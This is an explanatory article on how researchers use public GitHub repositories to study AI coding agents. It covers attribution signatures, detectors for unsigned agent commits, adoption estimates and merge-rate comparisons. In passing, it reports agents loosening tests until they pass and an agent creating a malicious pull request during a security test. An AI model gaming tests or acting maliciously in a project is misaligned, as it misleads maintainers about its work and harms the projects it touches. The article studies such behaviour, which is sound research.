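# Public code repositories as evidence of how AI coding agents behave

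## What does a public code repository record of an agent's work?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands, step by step, until it generates a message that the task is done. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are among the best-known products. Developers give them whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or building a feature. Much of the resulting code is published on GitHub, the most common platform for hosting software projects, where anyone can read it. Since 2025, researchers have collected very large numbers of these contributions to study how agents behave in ordinary use, including whether maintainers accept their code, whether it keeps working well over time, and whether agents follow bad practices such as loosening a test until it passes.

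The model is only one part of an agent. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a simple loop. A program sends the model the task description. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the program runs that tool (sometimes after asking the user for permission), adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies that the task is complete. This program, called the harness, supplies the instructions, tools and permissions, and a poor one can ruin a capable model's work. When the .NET team at Microsoft first turned on Copilot's coding agent in May 2025, the agent ran in a sandbox whose firewall blocked packages the project needs to build. The agent therefore submitted code it could not compile, and onlookers on Hacker News and Reddit blamed the AI.

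### One pull request, from bug report to merge

A repository contains a project's files and the history of changes to them. That history consists of commits, each a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message. The changes appear as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. Work in progress usually sits on a branch, a separate line of commits that doesn't change the main version. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the main version.

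On Saturday, 11 October 2025, Stephen Toub of the .NET team used a phone at a child's birthday party to assign more than twenty bug reports to Copilot. Toub described this in a post for Microsoft the following March, and readers can check that description against the GitHub page for one of the resulting pull requests, number 120619 in the dotnet/runtime repository (GitHub, 2025).

According to the bug report (an "issue" on GitHub), programs could crash with an error if they called a function named GetPath from several threads at once on the same JSON data. Toub suspected that two threads might each build their own copy of an internal dictionary, so that a lookup in one copy would miss objects that belonged to the other. In the prompt, he asked Copilot to "validate or dispute my hypothesis" and then write a fix.

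Copilot opened a branch called copilot/fix-thread-safety-issue and a pull request with "WIP" (work in progress) in its title. The diff touched two files. In the first, the agent replaced a plain assignment with an atomic operation so that all threads use the same dictionary. In the second, it added a test that runs 100 parallel tasks 20 times. The agent also wrote the pull request's description, which contained a summary, a checklist of steps, and a statement that all 49,652 tests passed.

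The change then went to review, where other people, and now other programs, read the diff and comment on it. An automated Copilot reviewer read both files and had no comments. Toub's review took about ten minutes, most of it on two small clean-ups, and the agent finished a second round of work 37 minutes after the first. The second round left conflicting descriptions on the page. According to the automated reviewer's summary, the change preserves an existing memory barrier, an instruction that controls the order of memory operations, but the agent's checklist includes removing it. Presumably both were right when written, and the removal was one of Toub's clean-ups. A researcher who feeds the whole page to a classifier to look for false descriptions could easily count this as one.

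Meanwhile, GitHub had run the project's automated checks (continuous integration, or CI), which build the software and run its tests in a setup chosen by the project rather than the agent. Of the 86 checks, 84 passed, and the other two did not block the merge. On 13 October Toub merged the pull request, adding its changes to the main version as commit c277a32, and deleted the branch.

An ordinary merge adds each of a branch's commits to the main history, while a squash merge combines them into one new commit. If an agent wrote three of the original commits and a person wrote the fourth, the main history no longer separates their work after a squash merge. In such cases, Robbes and colleagues label the whole squashed commit AI-assisted, and they acknowledge that this loses some precision.

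### What stays on the page and what drops out

For a pull request like Toub's, GitHub keeps the title and description, the commits and their diffs, the reviews and line-by-line comments, the check results, and a dated log of events. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected most of these kinds of records in *AIDev*, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. For the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity), the dataset also includes 88,576 commits, 325,500 timeline events and the review comments. Several later studies use the dataset, including *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026).

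The user's prompt is usually missing. Pull request 120619 is an exception, because Copilot pasted both the issue and Toub's instructions into the pull request's description. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that more often only the finished output is available, with no sign of how closely a developer supervised the agent or edited its code. The trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, commands and edits, is usually missing too. Codex saves one and links to it from the pull request, but the link leads to a login page on OpenAI's servers.

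Public repositories record abandoned attempts more fully for some agents than for others. Copilot tends to open a pull request early and revise in public, so some of its abandoned attempts stay visible. Of 878 agent pull requests in dotnet/runtime up to March 2026, for example, 59 contain no changed lines. Codex users tend to iterate in private first, so the public record of Codex starts later, when the work looks better. This difference can favor Codex when the two are ranked.

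Repositories often omit the model version as well. Pull request 120619 is credited to Copilot, a product that can run on different models, and Toub's account for Microsoft narrows the model down only to Claude Sonnet 4.0 or 4.5. This is probably the most damaging gap for anyone trying to connect behaviour to a particular model's training.

Some projects publish fuller logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, including the prompts and 2 million tool calls. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits, so an ordinary commit history would omit the rest. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, and in 25% the human wrote all of it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 of these sessions with 14,789 others from chat histories that developers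 had committed to their own repositories. Both collections over-represent people willing to publish their conversations with an agent.

*AgentLogs* (2026) avoids that problem. The dataset, released in August, covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent platform in 40,565 popular public repositories. It includes failed sessions, and developers did not have to opt in. The logs contain prompts, intermediate reasoning and tool calls. However, they cover only one platform. When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, outsiders can still see little more than the pull request or the commit.

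### Why outsiders use it anyway

Other sources of evidence are worse for anyone outside the companies that build agents. Earlier AI assistants completed lines of code inside an editor and left no mark in the repository, so researchers had to study them through small experiments, surveys, or usage data from firms that could collect it, often the makers of the tools. Users' own impressions are unreliable. Robbes and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed the Cursor agent had cut their working time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. Benchmarks come with full logs, but the tasks are artificial and no one has to maintain the resulting code.

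Public repositories contain work on real projects, and anyone can study them or repeat a measurement without a company's permission. The evidence still depends partly on companies, because a tool's maker decides whether the tool signs its commits. Users can also turn the signature off, so every count of agent work is incomplete.

### How much agent work there is

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues estimated the adoption of coding agents by counting the projects that contained traces of them. They examined 128,018 GitHub projects on 21 February 2026. Each had at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, was not a copy of another project, and had been active in the previous three months. They found 15,467 projects with configuration or instruction files for agents, or with an entry telling the version-control system to ignore such files. Another 12,951 had no such files but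 did have commits or pull requests marked as an agent's work. Together, these projects make up 22.20% of the sample.

The upper estimate relies on a guess that agent commits are as hard to spot in projects without agent files as in projects with them. Only 61.03% of projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. At that rate, the 12,951 projects would represent about 12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220 projects, and the total would rise to 28.66%.

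*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the same analysis, run in early April. It estimates that 26.46% to 32.89% of the older projects had adopted coding agents, compared with 71.83% to 76.15% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. The higher range probably overstates adoption, because a project only a few months old needs a burst of activity to reach the threshold of 100 commits and 5,000 lines, and agents are good at producing such bursts.

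*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports the most recent large count, from 16 October 2026. It covers all 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars that GitHub's search returned in thirteen programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, the two main formats for instructing agents, at the top level. Among the 89 most-starred repositories the share was 59.6%. Because this census looked for two file names and ignored commits, the 26.3% is not evidence that growth has stalled since April. In April only 12.29% of the older, mostly less popular projects had any visible agent file. The company Amplifying (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on 1 December, but with a sample this small the share could vary widely from one draw to the next.

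Adoption in this sense can mean very little use. In the median February project with visible agent commits, 6.7% of commits carried an agent's mark. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 repositories over three months, and the median repository had one or two. A small set of projects accounts for most of the heavy use. Devin, an autonomous agent, may be the extreme case. It opened 780 pull requests between January and June 2026 in the 215 repositories covered by *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, and 724 of them went to a single repository.

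### Comparing agents with humans

That concentration complicates the most natural question about this material, which is whether agents do something more or less often than people. Studies often answer with an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of an event divided by the other's. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Other values are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If agents do something 90% of the time and humans 80%, the odds are 9 and 4 and the odds ratio is 2.25, but agents are only 1.125 times as likely to do it.

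In a hypothetical Project A, people do most of the work, and almost every change is expected to include tests. In a hypothetical Project B, agents do nearly all the work, and changes seldom include tests.

| | Human pull requests that change tests | Agent pull requests that change tests | Odds ratio, agents to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 720 of 900 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 2.25 |
| Project B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 1.71 |
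| Both pooled | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 0.20 |

Agents lead by ten points in each project but trail by 38 points overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled comparison mostly reflects agents working mainly in project B. A within-repository analysis compares agents with humans inside each project, then combines the differences. One standard method, the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, sums (agent yes × human no) / total across projects and divides the result by the sum of (agent no × human yes) / total. Here that gives an odds ratio of (16.2 + 21.6) / (7.2 + 12.6) ≈ 1.91, which favors agents, whereas the pooled ratio of 0.20 favors humans.

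Overall, 36% of these agent pull requests change tests, but this pooled figure is not a sound basis for judging whether agents neglect tests.

Matching agent work to human work within the same repository can reduce the amount of usable data. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 Claude Code pull requests to 567 human ones by the same developers in the same projects. The study had to drop 176 agent pull requests that had no match and go back as far as April 2024 to find enough human ones. Differences that a comparison doesn't control for can also affect its result. Zarzycki found that projects about language models or agents were over-represented among those with agent instruction files, with an odds ratio of 2.76 against projects of similar popularity in the same language. The ratio fell to 1.54 once the analysis also accounted for age and activity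 and excluded projects that build tools for agents.

Even within a single repository, agents and people rarely do the same jobs. In dotnet/runtime, 56% of merged agent pull requests touched a test file, compared with 38% of human ones, an odds ratio of about 2.1 from this repository's data alone. Microsoft attributes this partly to maintainers giving Copilot a disproportionate share of the test-writing.

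## How do researchers know that an agent wrote a change?

To compare agents with people, researchers must sort changes into agent work and human work. Git, the software that stores a repository's history, records an author for every commit, but that field contains whatever name and email address the committing program supplied. If an agent on a developer's laptop commits under the developer's name, the field looks the same as if the developer had written the code. Researchers therefore search for attribution signatures, which are marks that name the agent, and usually count any change without one as human.

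### How AIDev finds agent pull requests

The AIDev dataset began with five GitHub searches. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) published the search terms in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, along with the first release. The table below shows these terms and the size of the 2026 version. The totals come from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), and the last column, which covers repositories with more than 100 stars, comes from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026).

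| Agent | What the search looks for | Pull requests | In popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with "codex/" | 814,522 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with "copilot/", opened by the Copilot account | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with "cursor/" | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | Opened by Devin's bot account | 29,744 | 4,827 |
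| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 459 |

Each search also has a start date, to help exclude pull requests that the agent didn't write. The Codex search begins on 16 May 2025, when OpenAI released the product, because an older branch called "codex/something" would be unrelated to it.

Some of these marks are much easier to remove than others. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so the developer can't easily hide them. The other three agents use the account of whoever launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). AIDev misses a Codex pull request if the user changes the default branch prefix, and a Claude Code pull request if the user deletes the co-author line. Because AIDev finds Claude Code pull requests by searching for that line, all 458 that Ghaleb (2026) examined in *AgenTag* were certain to contain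 it. Researchers therefore can't use AIDev to measure how often Claude Code users leave the line in.

Codex accounts for 87% of the full AIDev dataset and 65% of the popular subset, so an average over all agents mostly reflects Codex. The human comparison group is small, with 6,618 pull requests, and includes only repositories with more than 500 stars, whereas the cutoff for the agent subset is 100.

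The name AIDev also now covers several datasets. The first release had 456,535 pull requests and ended on 22 June 2025. The 2026 version has 932,791 and runs to the end of July 2025. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) uses version 4, which has 2.7 million pull requests, continues into November 2025 and includes 6,673 repositories with at least 100 stars. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses a download from August 2026 that covers six agents and has 71,677 pull requests, also from 6,673 popular repositories. Version 5 runs to 31 March 2026. However, *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), published in September, uses a revision in which the pull requests end on 30 July 2025, and describes the May 2026 update as a change to metadata only.

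The date of a paper's data matters more than its publication date, because a paper from autumn 2026 may describe agents as they were in spring 2025, several model generations earlier.

### Traces in commits and configuration files

Khosravani and Mockus searched commits and files instead of pull requests. Their source was World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller hosts. They sorted the traces that agents leave into four types, with these examples from the archive's December 2024 snapshot:

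- A bot account. The agent commits under one registered name and email address. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had 7,972 commits of this kind.
- A message signature. The agent adds a fixed phrase to the commit message. The coding platform Replit writes "Generated by Replit", which appeared in 385,668 commits.
- An author-name suffix. The commit carries the developer's own name with a tag attached. Aider, a tool for the terminal, adds "(aider)", and the suffix led to 355 developers and 25,215 commits. A search for Aider's configuration files would have found four.
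- A configuration file only. The project contains instructions for the agent, but almost no commit names it. Copilot's instruction file was in 92,276 projects and Cursor's in 28,909, while Cursor's commit count was zero.

The last type is the weakest evidence, because a file shows that someone set up a tool, not that anyone used it. The tool may also not be a coding agent. GitHub did not offer its coding agent as a public preview until May 2025, so developers must have written most of the 92,276 Copilot files for the earlier Copilot assistant.

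One agent can leave several types of trace. Claude Code normally commits under the developer's name and credits itself in the message. Khosravani and Mockus searched the October 2025 snapshot for commits with either Anthropic's email address in the author field or a signature in the message, and found 850,157 from Claude Code. Searching the author field alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of the total. A study that looked only for bot accounts would have missed the rest and ranked Claude Code fifth among agents rather than second.

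Khosravani and Mockus then checked 495 detections by hand. All 184 bot-account matches were correct. Across several agents, matches based on message signatures were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 sample and 90.5% in the April 2026 sample. For name suffixes, the figures were 79% and 87%. Some of the false matches were people named Claude. They call their count of 850,157 Claude Code commits a lower bound, since other commits by the agent may carry no trace of it. Given the rate of false matches in the same snapshot, I would read the count as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

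In a sample of 50 configuration files, 92% were genuine. Of the 21,078 projects with Claude files in the April 2026 snapshot, 63.6% also had commits with a Claude signature. Robbes and colleagues found a similar share, 61%, for agents in general in a different sample. The other projects might have abandoned the tool, or might use it daily with signatures switched off.

### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

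Codex has 814,522 pull requests in AIDev and 843 commits in the census, while Claude Code has 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The two datasets cover periods that differ by a few months, but that explains little of the gap. When Khosravani and Mockus restricted the commit search to AIDev's period, they found 7,102 repositories with Claude Code commits, and 79% of those were missing from AIDev's Claude Code data. The commit search found Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had found it. The overlap is much larger for Devin, which works through both pull requests and commits. Of the 4,747 repositories where AIDev found Devin, 3,657 also appeared in the commit data.

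Khosravani and Mockus attribute the pattern to squash merging. Codex and Cursor run in the cloud and submit their work as pull requests. When a maintainer squashes a pull request, a mark that was only on the branch or the original commits can disappear. Claude Code more often commits straight to the repository, so its signature enters the history unchanged.

Squashing a pull request's commits into one doesn't always erase the evidence that an agent wrote them. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified Copilot's commits by its author account, and many of those commits have messages in the format of a squash merge. Copilot opens pull requests under its own account and can remain the author of the squashed commit. Codex opens them under the developer's account, so the squashed commit may show no sign of the agent.

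The low Codex count also depends on the search rule. Codex has no bot account in the census, and Khosravani and Mockus count a commit as its work only if the message contains "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli". Their earlier, looser search for "codex" had returned human commits about unrelated projects with that word in their names. Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study because their rules could not identify its commits. Some Codex commits may have had no identifying mark even before a squash merge.

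In studies of acceptance, reverts or testing, a sample of pull requests from 2025 therefore provides a lot of evidence about Codex and very little about Claude Code, while the reverse is true of a sample of commits. The kind of work sampled can also differ, since even a single agent, Devin, shows a different mix of tasks in pull requests than in commits.

### Signatures depend on settings

According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its commit attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its attribution off.

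Microsoft changed the default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases of VS Code, its widely used code editor. Heise's *WTF* reported that developers were angry when the editor began adding Copilot to commit messages by default. The setting was meant to apply only where Copilot had helped with the change, but 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* documents a commit where the editor added the line by mistake. The project, run by the standards body for mobile networks, opened an issue to remove it. A monthly chart of commits that name Copilot as co-author would jump when such a default was introduced and drop when it was removed, even if developers' use of Copilot had not changed.

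Product changes can alter the record in less visible ways too. On 5 August 2025, GitHub changed Copilot so that it acts only on comments that mention it by name. Before that date, a comment from one human reviewer to another could start another round of agent work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* therefore excludes all earlier pull requests, which reduced its sample from 19,738 finished pull requests to 13,583.

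Sometimes the available evidence doesn't show who wrote a change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said that AI had helped only with autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's signature, so the usual rule would label them as human-written.

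A signature search would probably also miss the malicious pull request that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered on 28 July 2026. An agent had created it on a real open-source project during a security test.

### Detecting agent commits without a signature

Researchers could do without signatures if agents wrote in a recognizable way. Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2% for telling AIDev's five agents apart. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items found, and 100% is perfect.) But that classifier starts from pull requests already known to come from an agent. Telling agents from people is harder. *AgenTag* reaches an F1 score of 89% on that task with the signatures removed, using samples with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests.

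Horikawa and colleagues tested detection under more realistic conditions, since real repositories aren't split equally between agent and human commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories created before 29 March 2020. About five million of these predate coding agents. Of the rest, which date from June 2025 to August 2026, 169,761 are signed by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google's agent Jules, and 2,654,096 have no agent signature. The researchers deleted the signatures, replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder, trained detectors on some of the repositories and tested them on others. Agents had signed 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in the main test.

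The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But the highest precision was 0.332, so about two of every three commits that detector flagged had no agent signature.

Both numbers can be true because precision, unlike AUC, depends on how common agent commits are. In a sample of 10,000 commits at the observed share, agents would have written 590 and humans 9,410. The most precise detector found 49.7% of agent commits, which would be 293 of the 590. Its precision was 0.332, so it would have flagged about 883 commits in total, including about 590 by humans, or 6.3% of the human commits. The detector flags agent commits at about eight times the rate of human ones, but its precision is low because there are about sixteen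 times as many human commits. With the same error rates, its precision would be 89% in a sample split equally between agents and humans.

The true precision may be higher than 0.332. Commits with no signature count as human in this test, so a correct flag on unsigned agent work counts as an error. Horikawa and colleagues plan to inspect the highest-scoring "human" commits by hand, which should show how much this lowers the measured precision.

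#### What the detectors pick up

Detectors distinguish agent commits from human ones mostly by the commit message. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. One detector uses 32 features of each commit and reaches an AUC of 0.792. Removing the features that describe the message lowers the AUC to 0.645, while removing any other group of features barely changes it. A simpler detector that uses only three counts (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reaches 0.789.

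The code itself is much weaker evidence. The best result from the diff alone was 0.716, and part of that reflects the size of the change. Horikawa and colleagues also paired agent commits with human ones from the same repository, programming language and month, with messages and changes of similar size. On these pairs, the 32-feature detector's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543 for Claude Code, barely better than guessing, and from 0.824 to 0.692 for Copilot. Given 16 labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a much stronger model, scored 0.802 on a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, about the same as the simpler detectors.

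Ghaleb found the same thing in pull requests, where descriptions and commit messages contain nearly all of the information that identifies an agent. This makes detection fragile, because a user can ask an agent for short, plain messages, and a vendor can change the style for all users in an update.

#### New agents and later months

A detector for general use must also recognize agents that were not in its training data. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by leaving out one agent at a time and every repository in which it appeared. With Claude Code left out, the 32-feature detector had an AUC of 0.702. The detector based on the words in messages and diffs, which had done best in the main test, dropped to 0.524. At the cutoff that worked best for known agents, the 32-feature detector caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

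Cursor, Devin and Jules were easier to recognize when left out of training, with AUCs of about 0.9, though the samples were small. Even so, about 98% of the commits flagged in the test for Jules were written by people, because Jules had written so few of the commits tested.

A detector's performance also changes over time. One detector, trained on commits from June 2025 and not retrained, had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. It may have been relying on template text. Copilot's pull requests often begin with a commit called "Initial plan", and a squash merge can copy that line into the final commit message. The share of Copilot messages with the line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later recovered. A chart of Copilot's activity based on the detector's output could therefore have shown a false decline.

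Detectors like these can help a maintainer decide which commits to look at first. They can't supply the labels for a study of agent behaviour, partly because the results would be circular. A detector that mostly finds long messages and large changes would fill the "agent" group with them, and researchers studying that group would conclude that agents write long messages and make large changes, whether or not that is true of agents in general.

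### What mislabelling does to a comparison

For now, most studies rely on signatures, and their human groups contain some agent work. Ghaleb searched AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests for explicit evidence of an agent, such as a co-author line that names a tool or a link to an agent session, and found it in 334 (5.0%). This count leaves out any agent-written pull requests that lacked such evidence.

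To look for unmarked cases, Ghaleb ran a classifier without access to the marks. It rated 693 pull requests in the human group (10.5%) as more likely than not to be an agent's. The classifier seems to detect something real, because 39% of the pull requests it was most confident about had explicit marks, compared with 5% overall. Ghaleb treats the 10.5% as an upper bound, but the true share could be higher. The classifier learned what human work looks like from this same group, which includes some agent work, so it may have learned to classify some agent work as human.

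The effect on a comparison is simple to calculate. Let *a* be the rate of some habit in agent changes, *h* the true rate in human changes, and *c* the share of the "human" group that is really unmarked agent work. If marked and unmarked agent work have the same rate, the study will measure a human rate of

(1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *a*.

Suppose that agents show a habit in 6% of changes and humans in 2%, a true ratio of 3. If a fifth of the changes in the human group are unmarked agent work, the measured human rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%, and the measured ratio is only about 2.1.

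| Unmarked agent work in the "human" group | Human rate as measured | Ratio, agents to humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| 10.5% | 2.4% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2.1 |

Under this assumption, the error always makes agents and humans look more alike but never reverses their order. Studies therefore probably understate the differences they find and may miss small ones. Human work in the agent group has the same effect. If a tenth of the "agent" changes in the last row were really human, perhaps because of a faulty signature or a squash merge that combined agent and human work, the measured agent rate would be 5.6% and the ratio 2.0.

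This assumption could easily be wrong, though, because developers who remove signatures might use agents differently from those who leave them in. Some may check the code so thoroughly that they regard it as their own, so the contamination would matter less than the table suggests. Others may want to hide careless work from a project that bans AI. If unmarked agent work showed the habit 12% of the time, the measured human rate in the 20% case would be 4.0% and the ratio would fall to 1.5. If that rate were above 22%, humans would appear to be worse than agents.

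Nobody has a good estimate of *c* for current data. The 5.0% comes from pull requests opened between January and June 2025, when far fewer projects used agents, so the share is probably higher in newer samples. Comparing agent commits with human commits from before such tools existed avoids this problem, but habits also change over time for other reasons. Horikawa and colleagues found that unsigned commits in the same 1,224 repositories had longer messages and changed more lines per file in 2025 and 2026 than in 2020 and 2021. They recommend using human commits from the same period as the agent commits. Messages had already begun to lengthen by 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were common, but most of the growth in lines changed per file came later. Some of that later growth may be unsigned agent work.

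## How often are agents' pull requests accepted, and what does acceptance measure?

Acceptance is the easiest outcome to study because GitHub stores the time of every merge. Researchers divide the number of merged pull requests by a total, but they choose very different totals, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) took the simplest approach, counting all 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's popular subset, and found that 71.5% had been merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left out pull requests that were still open, since nobody had decided on them yet. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also left these out, and included only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in repositories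 with an MIT or Apache licence, both of which let others reuse the code freely.

| | All pull requests (Ehsani and colleagues) | Without open ones (Nakashima and colleagues) | Closed, with outside comment and permissive licence (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% of 21,799 | 85.8% of 20,993 | 77.9% of 2,002 |
| Cursor | 65.2% of 1,541 | 74.6% of 1,347 | 74.5% of 569 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% of 459 | 71.3% of 380 | 71.9% of 139 |
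| Devin | 53.8% of 4,827 | 55.5% of 4,673 | 61.6% of 2,252 |
| Copilot | 43.0% of 4,970 | 55.0% of 3,891 | 68.0% of 2,194 |
| Human | not counted | 82.6% of 6,149 | not counted |

Codex leads in all three columns, but its lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10.

### Why Copilot's rate is 45% in one study and 68% in another

Two studies that started from the same 4,970 Copilot pull requests report different acceptance rates. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) report 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, and Pinna and colleagues report 68%.

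A small part of the gap comes from how the rates were averaged. Rahman and colleagues averaged the rates for ten task types without weighting them by size, so 44 performance pull requests count as much as 1,993 bug fixes. Counting every pull request equally gives 43.0%.

Open pull requests account for the next 12 points. When the data collection ended, 1,079 of Copilot's pull requests (22%) were still open, compared with 4% of Codex's. Rahman and colleagues included these in the total, so they lower the acceptance rate as much as rejections do. This reduces Copilot's rate because it opens pull requests early. Without the open ones, Copilot's rate is 55.0%.

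The last 13 points come from the conditions on comments and licences, which cut the sample from 3,891 to 2,194. By subtraction, projects had merged only about 38% of the 1,697 pull requests removed. The same conditions lowered the rate for Codex to 77.9%. They removed 90% of its closed pull requests, and projects had merged about 87% of the ones removed. Pinna and colleagues don't report the effect of each condition separately, but the comment requirement probably matters more, because a licence has no obvious connection with merging.

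That requirement also affects agents differently, because Copilot opens pull requests from its own account and Codex opens them from the developer's. If a developer assigns a task to Copilot and then comments on the result, the pull request qualifies because Copilot is its creator. If the developer does the same with Codex, the developer is the creator, so the pull request qualifies only if somebody else also comments. The 68% therefore includes Copilot work that only the developer who assigned it looked at, whereas the 77.9% for Codex mostly excludes such work.

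Pinna and colleagues' figure is a reasonable estimate of how often a Copilot pull request succeeds once it has attracted attention. Copilot's general success rate is much lower than that, but probably higher than 43%, since some of the open pull requests must have been merged later.

### Tasks and projects

Acceptance also depends on the kind of work. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 79% of their changes to automated checks, but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Agents may be better at documentation, or reviewers may be less strict about it, as Pinna and colleagues point out.

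The mix of tasks doesn't explain Codex's lead. Projects merged 82% of its bug fixes, compared with 43% of Devin's and 42% of Copilot's, and Codex has the highest merge rate in nearly every other category. The exceptions are categories where another agent had few pull requests, such as changes to automated checks, where Cursor had 16.

The mix of projects is a better explanation. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 closed agent pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, up to 20 November 2025. They fitted a model in which the log-odds of a merge are a sum of several terms:

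log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + agent + period + repository

Here *p* is the probability that a pull request is merged, and the repository term represents each project's tendency to merge pull requests. The model estimates each agent's merge rate in a project with an average tendency.

| | Merged, raw count | Estimate for an average project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 75.8% of 219 | 84.3% |
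| Codex | 90.0% of 6,057 | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 53.8% of 541 | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 69.4% of 1,259 | 59.6% |
| Devin | 37.8% of 1,355 | 43.0% |

After adjusting for project, Codex's estimated acceptance rate drops by more than 16 points, and Claude Code takes first place. The size of the drop suggests that many Codex pull requests come from projects that merge almost everything. The new ranking is uncertain, because Claude Code's estimate is based on only 219 pull requests and its lead over Codex is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). This type of model also assumes that a project's tendency to merge is unrelated to which agent it uses. If Claude Code users work in projects that merge more readily, Claude Code's estimate may partly reflect those projects rather than the agent.

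Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time between each repository's first and last agent pull request into four equal parts. The estimated merge rates were 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, with no significant differences. This is evidence that projects don't accept a larger share of agent pull requests as they gain experience with them, at least over months. The comparison provides little evidence about whether newer models do better, because one repository's first quarter can fall in the same month as another's last.

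Pinna and colleagues found a clear rise in acceptance rate only for Devin, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues saw no consistent trend for Devin in the Python projects they studied. All of these pull requests are at least a year old, and the models behind the agents have improved a great deal since.

### Comparison with human pull requests

In Nakashima and colleagues' data, 82.6% of human pull requests were accepted, a lower rate than Codex's but higher than those of the other four agents. This comparison pools projects, so differences between them also affect it. Watanabe and colleagues avoid that problem by using a matched sample, in which projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The odds of a merge were therefore about half as high for Claude Code (5.2 against 10.1).

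The merged pull requests from the two groups were similar. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours for Claude Code and 1.04 hours for humans, and 54.9% of Claude Code's merged pull requests had only their initial commit, compared with 58.5% of the humans'. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent, because the developers gave it a different mix of tasks, with more refactoring and documentation.

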